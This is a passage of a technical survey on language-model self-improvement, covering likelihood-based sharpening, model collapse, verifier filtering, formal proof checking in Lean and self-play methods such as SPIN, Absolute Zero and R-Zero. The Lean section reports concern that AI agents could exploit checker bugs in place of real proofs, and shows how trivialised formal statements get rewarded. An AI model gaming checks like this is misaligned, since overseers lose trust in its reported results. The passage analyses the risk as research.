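### Coverage and the cost of the search

If a model has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the best answer in each sample, then the probability that the answer appears at least once is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, in 100 samples and 95% in 300. In general, $\ln(1/\rho)/p$ samples are enough to find an answer of probability $p$ with a chance of failure of at most $\rho$. If the answer's probability is one in a million, a 95% chance of finding it takes about three million samples.

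Huang and colleagues summarise this cost over all prompts in a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{1}{p_{\text{old}}(y^* \mid x)},$$

where $y^*$ is the likeliest response. A high value means poor coverage, and hard prompts dominate the average. If the likeliest response has a probability of 1 in 10 on half the prompts and 1 in 10,000 on the rest, $C$ is about 5,000.

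Their lower bound applies to any algorithm that learns about the model only by sampling responses and reading off their probabilities. Suppose that the sharpened model must give the likeliest response more than half the time on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts. For some families $\Pi$ of possible models, every such algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{C \,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

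samples in total, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Best-of-$N$ fine-tuning comes close to this bound, so in the worst case no rival that draws a fixed number of samples per prompt can do much better.

If the number of samples varies by prompt, the total needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Sampling stops for a prompt once the number of samples reaches $\ln(2/\delta)$ divided by the highest probability of any response seen so far, where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of giving a response other than the most likely one. With $\delta = 0.1$, sampling stops after ten samples if the most likely of them has probability 0.3, since a likelier response would probably have appeared by then. The total still grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient.

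Exploration can remove even that dependence. A reinforcement learning algorithm can use a bonus to encourage unfamiliar responses, instead of only sampling from the starting model. Huang and colleagues prove that this helps when the model has a simple structure, for example when a response's log-probability is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Scores for a few responses then help predict the scores of responses that the algorithm hasn't sampled. The number of samples grows only polynomially with $d$, while $C$ can grow exponentially. The proof also requires the most likely response to beat every other by a fixed margin. Huang and colleagues call the example stylised, because anyone who knew the model's weights could sharpen it by scaling them up. Exploration also only reduces the number of samples needed, since its target is still the response that the starting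 model rates highest, whether or not that response is correct.

### What sharpening achieved

Huang and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models, including GPT-3.5, on six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. They drew 50 responses to each question and kept the most likely one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. Greedy decoding is a tougher baseline because it is already a crude form of sharpening. Keeping the most likely response beat greedy decoding for every model on at least one task, and on every task for at least one model, but not for every combination. In most cases the gains levelled off after 10 to 20 samples.

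They then fine-tuned two small models on the likeliest responses, choosing combinations of model and task where selection had looked especially promising.

| Model | Task | Relative gain in accuracy over greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH (competition problems) | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8k (school arithmetic) | 1.8% ± 0.6 |

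These are relative gains, so 19.2% would take a model from 40% to about 48%. They are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. Even so, they show that a model can learn to get some of the benefit of a search without repeating the search.

Tomihari and Sato report a larger effect on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, was right 50.8% of the time with ordinary sampling and 71.4% with power sampling. After fine-tuning on power samples for other problems, it reached 64.3% with ordinary sampling. But lowering the temperature raised the original model to 68.3% and the fine-tuned model to 72.2%, so training added only about four percentage points when both models used the lower temperature.

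In a control experiment on a network with random weights, power sampling made responses more likely under the network's own probabilities, as intended, but the network's accuracy remained at zero.

### When confidence predicts correctness

Tomihari and Sato show exactly what sharpening needs in order to help. Let $R(\alpha)$ be the average true quality of the responses to one prompt when their probabilities are proportional to $p_{\text{old}}^{\alpha}$. Then

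$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha} = \operatorname{Cov}\big(\text{true quality},\ \log p_{\text{old}}\big),$$

where the covariance is over responses drawn from the sharpened distribution. A little more sharpening improves the answers to a prompt only if better responses *to that same prompt* tend to be likelier.

A model's confidence can predict correctness well across a whole test but be useless for choosing among several answers to one question. This can happen when the model answers easy questions confidently and correctly, and hard questions hesitantly and wrongly. It is easy to measure the correlation across questions by mistake. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured both correlations on six datasets. Across questions, more probable responses were usually more often correct, and on MATH500 the relationship was nearly perfect once they had grouped responses into bins.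 Among 32 responses to the same question, the correlations centred on zero for every dataset except MATH500. Weighting votes by probability often gave worse results than a plain majority vote. They sampled at a low temperature, so the responses may have varied less than those in a typical training loop.

MATH problems therefore look like a favourable case. They produced the largest gains in Huang and colleagues' training experiments and are the main test for Tomihari and Sato, although Tomihari and Sato also report improvements on coding and science questions. Zenn and Geiping found that both correlations were stronger where the model was more accurate, which suggests that likelihood is least useful on the problems where a model most needs help. Huang and colleagues saw something similar with Llama3.2-3B, whose accuracy sometimes fell as they drew more samples. They attribute this to the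 model's poor performance on those tasks, which left the self-reward with little useful signal.

Likelihood also favours short responses, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A 100-token solution with a probability of 0.95 per token has a total probability of about 0.6%. A 20-token reply with 0.9 per token has 12%, although the model is less sure of each token. On GSM8k, selecting the most likely of GPT-3.5's responses favoured short ones that left out useful reasoning. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, found that the same bias can ruin training. They used reinforcement learning to maximise the likelihood of a three-billion-parameter model's responses, and its accuracy on MATH500 ended at 19.6%. When they used a fixed response length and left the end-of-text token out of the score, accuracy ended at 60.0%. Training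 against an answer key reached 66.9%.

The most likely response also may not contain the most likely answer. Suppose a model can reach the right answer through 100 different derivations, each with probability 0.5%, and gives one stock wrong reply with probability 2%. The right answer has a total probability of 50%, but the wrong reply is the most likely single response. Majority voting avoids this problem by counting every derivation of an answer toward that answer. In Huang and colleagues' tests, majority voting and likelihood per token both generally gave larger gains than raw likelihood.

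These refinements cannot correct a confident mistake. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with average log-probability per token as the reward. On 22 problems, the model grew more confident in its greedy answer, but training did not change whether that answer was right. On the other three, two answers became right and one became wrong. Training on one problem can still help with others. When they trained the model separately on each of six problems where its highest-scoring sample was usually wrong, its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. On those two, its most confident samples tended to be correct.

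Mittal and colleagues tried power sampling on harder problems, from recent AIME and HMMT competitions, with a stronger model of four billion parameters. It did worse than ordinary sampling, as did beam search, which looks for likely responses by extending several partial ones in parallel. Reinforcement learning that rewarded likely responses did better than either method if they stopped it early, but it was unstable, and training against an answer key consistently did best.

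### A ceiling set by the starting model

If sharpening explains the improvement, a closed loop can make a model only as accurate as its responses with the highest self-reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) describes the ceiling as the starting model's pass@k, which is a looser limit because it assumes a perfect verifier. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, at least one of the 50 samples was correct for most questions, so a better verifier could have found many more correct answers. However, some of the tasks were multiple-choice, where 50 attempts will usually include a lucky guess. Sharpening should also make a model's responses more reliable but less varied, and *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that post-trained models usually did better on the first attempt but gained less from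 repeated attempts.

The ceiling exists because the model supplies both the answers and the scores. Training with a likelihood-based score can exceed it if the answers come from elsewhere. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models to write reasoning that makes a reference answer more likely. As in sharpening, the score comes from the model's own probabilities, but the answer comes from the dataset, so training can promote an answer that the model would almost never have produced. Whether this works can depend on the form of the reward. If a piece of reasoning raises the probability of the reference answer from one in a billion to one in a million, a reward equal to the log-probability rises by 6.9, while a reward equal to the probability barely changes. On long free-form answers, training with the plain probability made no progress, while training with the log-probability did about as well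 as ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers.

Sharpening does not explain why a model's self-reward should agree with the truth. Huang and colleagues assume that it does, citing the success of earlier self-training methods. One possible reason is that models learn from text that is mostly correct, so correct continuations should be likelier. Zenn and Geiping consider this too simple, noting that beam search often finds likelier text of lower quality. A popular misconception can also be likely because many people have written it down. Majority voting can fail in a similar way, since it works if wrong answers vary and right ones match, but not if the model makes the same mistake most of the time. In the network with random weights, self-reward did not agree with the truth, so any agreement in a trained model must come from its earlier training, and therefore largely from data that people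 supplied.

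## The case that lasting improvement needs information from outside

A model's self-reward may agree with the truth only because the model learned from data that people supplied. If so, a closed loop draws on a fixed stock of outside information and never adds to it. Sceptics argue more generally that, over many rounds, a loop gains only what its verifier brings in from the world. They can accept that checking is easier than producing and that sharpening works, because they expect the gains from both to run out.

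Outside information can include facts that the model may lack, such as a laboratory measurement or an answer key. It can also include verdicts from a proof checker, which follow entirely from rules of logic. Those rules fit in a short program and may already be encoded in the model. By the data-processing argument, the checker adds almost no information, yet it can help a great deal because its verdicts don't depend on the model's own judgment. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) covers both cases by requiring that "proposals must encounter something they do not control", which is a weaker requirement than a supply of new facts and easier to defend.

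### Ranking verifiers by reliability

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the sources of scores from most to least reliable. The less reliable sources can usually score a wider range of tasks.

| Verifier | Why one might trust it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers and type systems | Sound by construction, so they accept no false proof | They apply only to formal statements |
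| Execution: tests, compilers, benchmarks | The program either runs correctly or it doesn't | Wrong code can pass every test |
| Learned judges: reward models, language models as judges | They can score almost any task | They are limited by their own competence, and a generator can exploit them |
| The model's own confidence, likelihood or agreement between samples | Cheap and always available | The easiest signal to game |

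They call the link between this order and demonstrated improvement "a qualitative pattern", "not a measured law". That caution is justified because mathematics and programming dominate the top two rows, and language models may do well at them for other reasons, such as plentiful training text. A fair test would train the same model on the same tasks with different verifiers. Mittal and colleagues' comparison comes close to this. Once they had removed the bias towards short responses, an answer key beat the model's own likelihood by only about seven percentage points.

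Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment called Mirror Loop, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round increased it again. The experiment measured how much the answers changed, not how much they improved, and the models' parameters stayed fixed throughout.

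Judges in the third row may be less independent than they look. Zenil tested 26 versions of openly available language models on predicting sequences of digits, and isolated the part of their behaviour that no mixture of simple rules could explain. This part correlated at 0.47 between models from the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. If this holds for ordinary tasks, a judge from the generator's own family will tend to miss the generator's characteristic mistakes. This evidence is only suggestive, because Zenil chose the comparison after an earlier one found no family effect.

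### How a model loses rare cases

The best-known evidence for the sceptical view is *model collapse*, the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on unfiltered model output. Finite samples are enough to start it, even without bias or bad judgement.

Suppose that half of a model's texts are about one common subject and the other half cover 50 rare subjects, each with a probability of 1%. The model writes 100 texts, and a new model learns to reproduce their proportions of subjects exactly. The chance that a given rare subject appears in none of the texts is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so on average 18 of the 50 rare subjects vanish in the first round. The new model gives them zero probability, so they can't come back. A subject that appears twice now has a probability of 2% and is safer for a while, but it can still vanish in a later round. If the process repeats, about 26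 rare subjects are gone after two rounds and more than 40 after ten.

This process does not favour the common subject. Each rare subject's *expected* share stays at 1% throughout, but a few rare subjects end up with large shares and many end up with none. A test that mostly covers the common subject would show no damage.

One can measure the loss by the probability $D$ that two random texts concern different subjects. With $N$ texts per round, two draws from the new model trace back to the same training text with probability $1/N$, and then they must match. Otherwise they behave like two draws from the old model. Hence

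$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{new}}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) D_{\text{old}}.$$

In the example, $D$ starts at about 0.75, and its expected value falls to about 0.27 after 100 rounds. Larger samples slow the loss but don't stop it. With 10,000 texts per round, subjects with a probability of 1% are safe for a long time, but those with a probability of 1 in 10,000 now have the 37% risk.

Sharpening shrinks the share of rare subjects much faster. Setting $\beta = 1$ squares every probability and rescales, which cuts the combined share of the 50 rare subjects from 50% to about 2% in one round, even with unlimited samples. A loop can therefore become more reliable on common problems while losing the unusual attempts it would need for harder ones.

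Shumailov and colleagues made the phenomenon widely known in *Nature* in 2024. They trained models in succession on the outputs of their predecessors, and the later models lost the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution and degenerated. Researchers still dispute the extent of the effect. Racca, Valko and Sanyal write in *Language Generation with Replay* (2026) that the evidence overall suggests performance gradually deteriorates *without an adequate supply of high-quality data*. Most of the later work concerns that condition.

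### Keeping real data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest remedy, which is to keep the old data and add to it. The benefit is easy to derive for a model that only estimates an average. Suppose that each new batch of data misses the current model's average by an independent random error with variance $v$. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after 100 batches the variance is $100v$. If all batches stay in the pool, the $k$-th batch makes up only $1/k$ of the data, so its error enters the estimate divided by $k$. The total variance is

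$$v\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \tfrac1{16} + \cdots\right) \;<\; 1.65\,v,$$

no matter how many rounds follow. By the hundredth batch, the original real data make up only 1% of the pool, yet the estimate has barely drifted. The calculation assumes batches of equal size and errors that don't grow. It also assumes that developers keep everything, so the training set grows in every round.

Unlike old data, fresh real data can add cases that the pool has lost or never contained. In the example with 50 rare subjects, suppose that 10 of the 100 texts in each round come from the world. A lost subject then has a nearly 10% chance of reappearing in any given round, and its average share returns to 1% in the long run.

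Mixing works less well if nobody can tell which data are real. Racca and colleagues study an idealised game in which a generator sees a stream of valid strings from an unknown language, chosen from a known class of possible languages, and must eventually produce only strings that are both valid and new. An adversary may insert any of the generator's earlier outputs into the stream, including wrong ones. The damage depends on the exact guarantee one wants:

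- If a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every language in the class, the inserted outputs do no harm, and the number of examples needed stays the same.
- If the number may depend on the language, some classes that a generator could handle before become impossible, even among *countable* classes, whose languages one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- If the generator only has to succeed eventually, on a stream that sooner or later shows every string of the language, all countable classes remain possible. Some larger classes don't.
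- If the generator must name a whole language contained in the true one, instead of producing single strings, the adversary can defeat it even when the class is finite.

In the first result, the generator ignores every example that matches something it produced earlier, much as a developer might use watermarks to remove a model's own text from the next training set. It also limits its early outputs so that it doesn't discard too many genuine examples. But the generator only has to produce valid, new strings to succeed in this game, and it could do that by writing forever about one common subject. The positive results therefore don't show that rare cases survive.

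### Filtering by a verifier

Feng and colleagues (2024) proposed the other main remedy, which is to let a verifier decide which synthetic data enter training. This remedy is the closest to a generate-and-score loop. A filter can raise the share of correct answers among those the model produces, but unlike real data, it cannot restore cases the model has stopped producing. Filtering therefore protects accuracy better than variety.

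Filtering also pulls the model towards whatever the verifier treats as correct. Suppose a model's guesses at a quantity follow a bell curve around 8 with a standard deviation of 1, while the true value is 10. The verifier wrongly estimates the value as 11 and accepts any guess between 9 and 13. If each new model centres its guesses on the average accepted one and keeps the same spread, the average moves from 8 to about 9.5 in the first round and to 10.0 in the second. Stopping there would make the verifier look excellent, but further rounds move the average past the true value and towards 11. The final error is half the initial one, but the model would converge to the true value only if the range of accepted guesses were centred on it.

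This supports the sceptics' claim that the verifier limits how far the model can improve. It also shows why early progress is poor evidence of a loop's final result.

### Zenil's argument

Zenil turned these observations into a general argument against unlimited self-improvement. Let $\alpha_t$ be the share of round $t$'s training data that comes from the world, with the rest coming from the current model. In the original version of the paper, Zenil argued that degeneration is inevitable if $\alpha_t$ approaches zero, as it must for a system that becomes independent of people. Finite samples lose variety, and nothing pulls the model's average back towards the truth, so the average drifts at random. Training several models on one another's outputs only delays degeneration, because errors they all share still go uncorrected.

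A later version of the paper withdraws the claim that a vanishing share is enough, although Chen and colleagues still cite it in the original form. What counts is whether the shares add up to infinity. If the new model reproduces its training mixture exactly, the distance from the truth shrinks by a factor of $1 - \alpha_t$ in each round, and after $T$ rounds the remaining fraction is

$$(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)\cdots(1-\alpha_T).$$

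Suppose the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, and only 1% of the initial error remains after 99 rounds. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum stays below 0.65, and half of the initial error is never corrected. A system can therefore rely less and less on outside information and still converge to the truth, as long as the outside share doesn't shrink too quickly.

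This calculation leaves out sampling noise, which brings back part of the original worry. If every round adds an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the long-run variance is about $5\sigma^2$ with a constant outside share of 10% and about $50\sigma^2$ with a share of 1%. As the share approaches zero, the variance is limited only by the range of possible values. To prevent this, a developer would also have to reduce the noise, for example by drawing larger samples in later rounds.

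A more basic limitation of Zenil's analysis is that the model in it imitates its own outputs without selecting among them. With unlimited samples, such a loop reproduces the same model. A generate-and-score loop reweights the outputs, and Huang and colleagues showed that reweighting by a model's own likelihood can raise its accuracy without outside data. Zenil's mathematics therefore doesn't rule out improvement in a closed loop, but it does show that imitation alone has no tendency to improve the model, so any improvement must come from selection.

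### A closed loop against two open ones

Zenil also compared the two kinds of loop in an experiment. In each of 48 tasks, a hidden rule drawn from a list of 11,250 generated a sequence of zeros and ones. Three loops started with the same eight digits and ran for 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the currently preferred rule generated the next digit, which was then added to the evidence. The other two loops received one digit per round from the hidden rule, one loop at a random position and the other at the position where the best candidate rules disagreed most.

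| Loop | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Hidden rules recovered | Average rounds to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 53.8% | 2% | 14.7 |
| Random true digits | 99.0% | 88% | 7.3 |
| Most informative true digits | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

The averages count each unrecovered rule as 15 rounds. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the closed loop learned almost nothing, even though its preferred rule agreed with all the evidence it had accepted. Someone who saw only this agreement could not have told the three loops apart.

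The result is clear but not surprising. Each true digit can at best halve the number of candidate rules. Eight digits reduce 11,250 candidates to about 44, and five or six more are enough to single one out, which is close to the five rounds the best loop took. The closed loop had no way to choose among the remaining candidates, because the information it already had did not determine the answer.

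The experiment's "verifier" also reveals the true digit, so it acts more as a source of data than as a judge of answers. Revealing the answer adds little to a verdict on a single binary digit, since rejecting a 0 already implies a 1, but it adds much more for a long proof or program, where a rejection rules out only one of countless candidates. How well a loop does with only accept-or-reject verdicts is a separate question, and the one that matters for most training of language models.

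Many useful answers, unlike the hidden rules, follow from what a learner already has. Another of Zenil's experiments shows how much computation can add in such cases. Zenil kept the first 16 digits fixed and searched over longer and longer candidate rules. At the largest search budget, averaging the predictions of all the rules that fitted the digits gave 74.8% accuracy on what came next. A small neural network trained on the same digits reached 54.4%. The search had an advantage because its candidates always included the true rule, but it used no additional data.

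Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, that no practical system needs to be fully closed, and that nobody knows the minimum outside grounding required. Formal mathematics is a good place to look for that minimum, because its outside check is exact and very small.

### What an exact checker makes possible

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking. In Lean, a widely used system, the user writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the *kernel* confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results.

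The main advantage of a proof checker in a generate-and-score loop is that its false positive rate is zero. This avoids the contamination trap, in which false acceptances outnumber rare successes. Even if the generator finds a correct proof only once in a million attempts, the checker accepts only that proof, so the loop can use very rare successes as long as the generator can produce them.

Exactness also allows very long arguments. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), from the Chinese news site 科学网, reports that the written version runs to more than 250,000 pages and is unpublished because of its length. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities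 certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the code has 175,187 modules, that its main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. No group of human referees could have done this checking. If a less exact reviewer had missed an error in one module in 10,000, the chance that a proof of this size was free of errors would have been about one in 40 million.

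The kernel is a program and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a flaw instead of writing the proof, which would be reward hacking. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to. Developers responded by building checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness. Two of these accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as did Lean's official kernel and several independent programs.

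It is harder to say how much of the success came from outside. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that the proof followed a 1995 exposition of the known argument, so the mathematical ideas came from people. The Riemann hypothesis had no known proof to follow. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), a person guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Lean verified each piece before others built on it, but supplied neither the plan nor the suggestion.

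The certificate is also valid regardless of how Claude was trained. It shows what a model can achieve when an exact checker is available, but not whether that ability came from earlier training against such a checker, from human mathematics in the training data, or from the search itself.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended, because the intention isn't in the code. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. If a formal version omits "positive", then $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$ refutes it, and the checker will correctly accept the refutation. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can also deliberately redefine the whole numbers, or operations such as addition, and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's theorem.

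The Riemann hypothesis had good protection against this. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, more than a year before anyone had a proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined that statement. Before certifying the result, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same statement. People still had to use their judgement, but only on a short definition instead of 17 million lines.

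Most new results lack such a statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a lesser corollary, so the code doesn't prove the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed the checker could easily have assumed so.

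In training, mistakes of this kind can accumulate. Suppose a program translates 10,000 problems into formal statements, and 1% of the translations accidentally make the problem trivial. A generator that can prove 5% of the genuine statements and all of the trivial ones will produce 495 genuine proofs and 100 trivial ones. The checker makes no errors, yet about one in six of the rewarded proofs solves the wrong problem, and training will favour whatever helped the generator find those proofs.

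## The case for training against an opponent: self-play

A proof checker can score any number of proofs, but training also needs statements worth proving. A fixed set of problems eventually stops being useful, because a model learns nothing more from problems it always solves. *Self-play* avoids this limit. Chen and colleagues define it as training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents.

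Self-play can also keep the difficulty matched to the learner's skill. A learner that plays a copy of itself wins about half the time, however strong it becomes. Verdicts are most informative when the success rate is near one half, since the variance of a right-or-wrong score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Difficulty can also rise with skill when one model sets problems for another. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a method for training search agents, simple questions earn the question writer less reward as the solver improves, so the question writer is pushed towards harder ones.

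A model can set itself problems that it can't yet solve. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that many problems are easier to make than to solve. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors of the product. The setter knows the answer because they started from it.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

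The best-known successes of self-play are two DeepMind programs from 2017, AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. Both follow the expert-iteration pattern, in which a network learns from its own tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate $v$ of who will win.

Before each move, the search tries many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B 10%, but A loses a group of stones five moves later. Once the search finds that loss, it mostly explores B. The share of the search that went to each move, $\pi(a)$, is therefore a better guide to play than the network's probabilities, $p(a)$. In DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero's network without search was about 2,100 Elo points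 weaker than the full program, which means it would almost never win a game against it.

When the game ends, the rules give a result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a),$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term teaches the network to imitate the search, so that it would now give B a high probability at a glance. The first teaches it to predict the winner, which improves the estimates that guide the next search.

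In self-play, the opponent and the rules correct different errors. If the network finds a trick that works only against a poor reply, its copy soon learns the right reply and the trick stops winning. But both copies could also evaluate the same positions wrongly. The results of finished games correct those evaluations, and neither player can influence how the rules decide a result.

### SPIN: playing against an older self

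Language models rarely have such rules. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses human writing instead. Its method, SPIN, starts from a model already trained on human-written responses $y$ to a set of prompts. In each round, the previous version (the opponent) writes a response $y'$ to every prompt. The new version learns to tell $y'$ from $y$, then becomes the opponent in the next round.

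The new model's own probabilities serve as the detector. Apart from a scale factor, its margin on a pair is

$$m = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)},$$

and training minimises $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The model can therefore widen the margin by making the human response more likely or its predecessor's response less likely. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the average score on a set of general benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, while further ordinary fine-tuning on the human responses brought no gain or made scores worse. The results were comparable to those of models that had also trained on 62,000 preference comparisons.

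SPIN has a definite stopping point. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that the training objective reaches its optimum only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the human ones, so the detector can no longer tell them apart. The SPIN opponent can therefore at most produce responses indistinguishable from the human ones, whereas an opponent in Go can keep improving past the best human players.

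Swamy and colleagues show that the opponent may contribute even less than this suggests. They consider a version with the linear loss $-m$ and with fresh responses from the model in training. The human half of the loss has the same gradient as ordinary fine-tuning. The other half depends on the average gradient of $\log p_\theta(y' \mid x)$ over the model's own responses:

$$\sum_{y'} p_\theta(y' \mid x)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y' \mid x) \;=\; \nabla \sum_{y'} p_\theta(y' \mid x) \;=\; \nabla 1 \;=\; 0.$$

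The opponent's responses cancel out on average and add only noise, so linear SPIN is ordinary fine-tuning.

The actual method differs in keeping the opponent fixed for a whole round and using a logistic loss. Chen, Deng and colleagues rejected the linear loss because a model could lower it without limit by making its old responses ever less likely. Even so, at the start of a round the model and its opponent are identical, so every margin is zero and the expected gradient is half that of ordinary fine-tuning. After that, the logistic loss gives more weight to pairs whose responses the model can't yet tell apart. SPIN's advantage must come from this reweighting and from the fixed opponent, since the opponent adds no information about what people write.

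### Absolute Zero: Python as the referee

SPIN's prompts also come from people, so it has no endless supply of problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model write the problems as well. As a *proposer* it sets programming tasks, and as a *solver* it attempts them. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing:

- In deduction, the solver predicts the output from the program and the input.
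- In abduction, it finds an input that produces a given output.
- In induction, it writes a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs, and must also get further, hidden examples right.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input. Python runs the program on the input and records the output. It rejects any program that crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Python also checks the solver's answers, so whether an answer is correct never depends on the model's judgment.

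The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If $\bar s$ is its average success rate on a task, the proposer earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar s = 0 \text{ or } \bar s = 1,\\ 1-\bar s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes this as a common choice. The formula rewards the proposer most for tasks that the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty. The reward is 0.9 for a task that the solver gets right once in ten attempts, and 0.5 for one that it gets right half the time.

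Absolute Zero's self-play loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training tasks were about code. The best model in the comparison that had trained on human-curated problems, 57,000 of them in mathematics, averaged 48.6, but it had started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from that same model. On tasks like those used in training, a 3-billion-parameter model levelled off during longer training, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were still improving after 200 steps.

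An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that most of this gain came from practising on checked tasks, with little help from rewarding the proposer for finding hard ones. When they trained only the solver and prompted the model to propose tasks, the 7B model's score still rose from 39.8 to 45.4. Training the proposer as well added another 1.4 points. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained proposer shared its parameters with the solver and so changed along with it.

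### R-Zero: no referee

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaced Python with mathematics questions. It trains two separate copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, in turn. In each round, the proposer trains against a frozen solver, then writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. A question enters the training set only if three to seven of the ten answers match the label. The solver then trains on these questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. The loop is closed because every "correct" answer comes from the solver itself.

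If $a$ is the share of the solver's answers that match the label, the proposer earns

$$1 - 2\left|a - \tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. A question with five matching answers out of ten earns 1, and one with nine earns 0.2. The drawback is that disagreement can have two causes. The question may be hard, or it may be badly posed. A question with two readings can split the solver evenly and earn full marks without having a right answer. The reward thus steers the proposer towards questions on which the vote is least trustworthy.

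The results for a four-billion-parameter model show both a benefit and a drawback. The maths scores are averages over seven benchmarks, and the starting score was 42.6. The label accuracies measure agreement with another model, Gemini.

| Round | Maths score, two models | Correct labels | Maths score, one shared model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
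| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and by the fourth the model was getting worse. Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, accounting for 3.7 of the 5.5 points gained in the first round. When one model played both roles, its score peaked immediately and its labels were worse throughout. Huang, Yu and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

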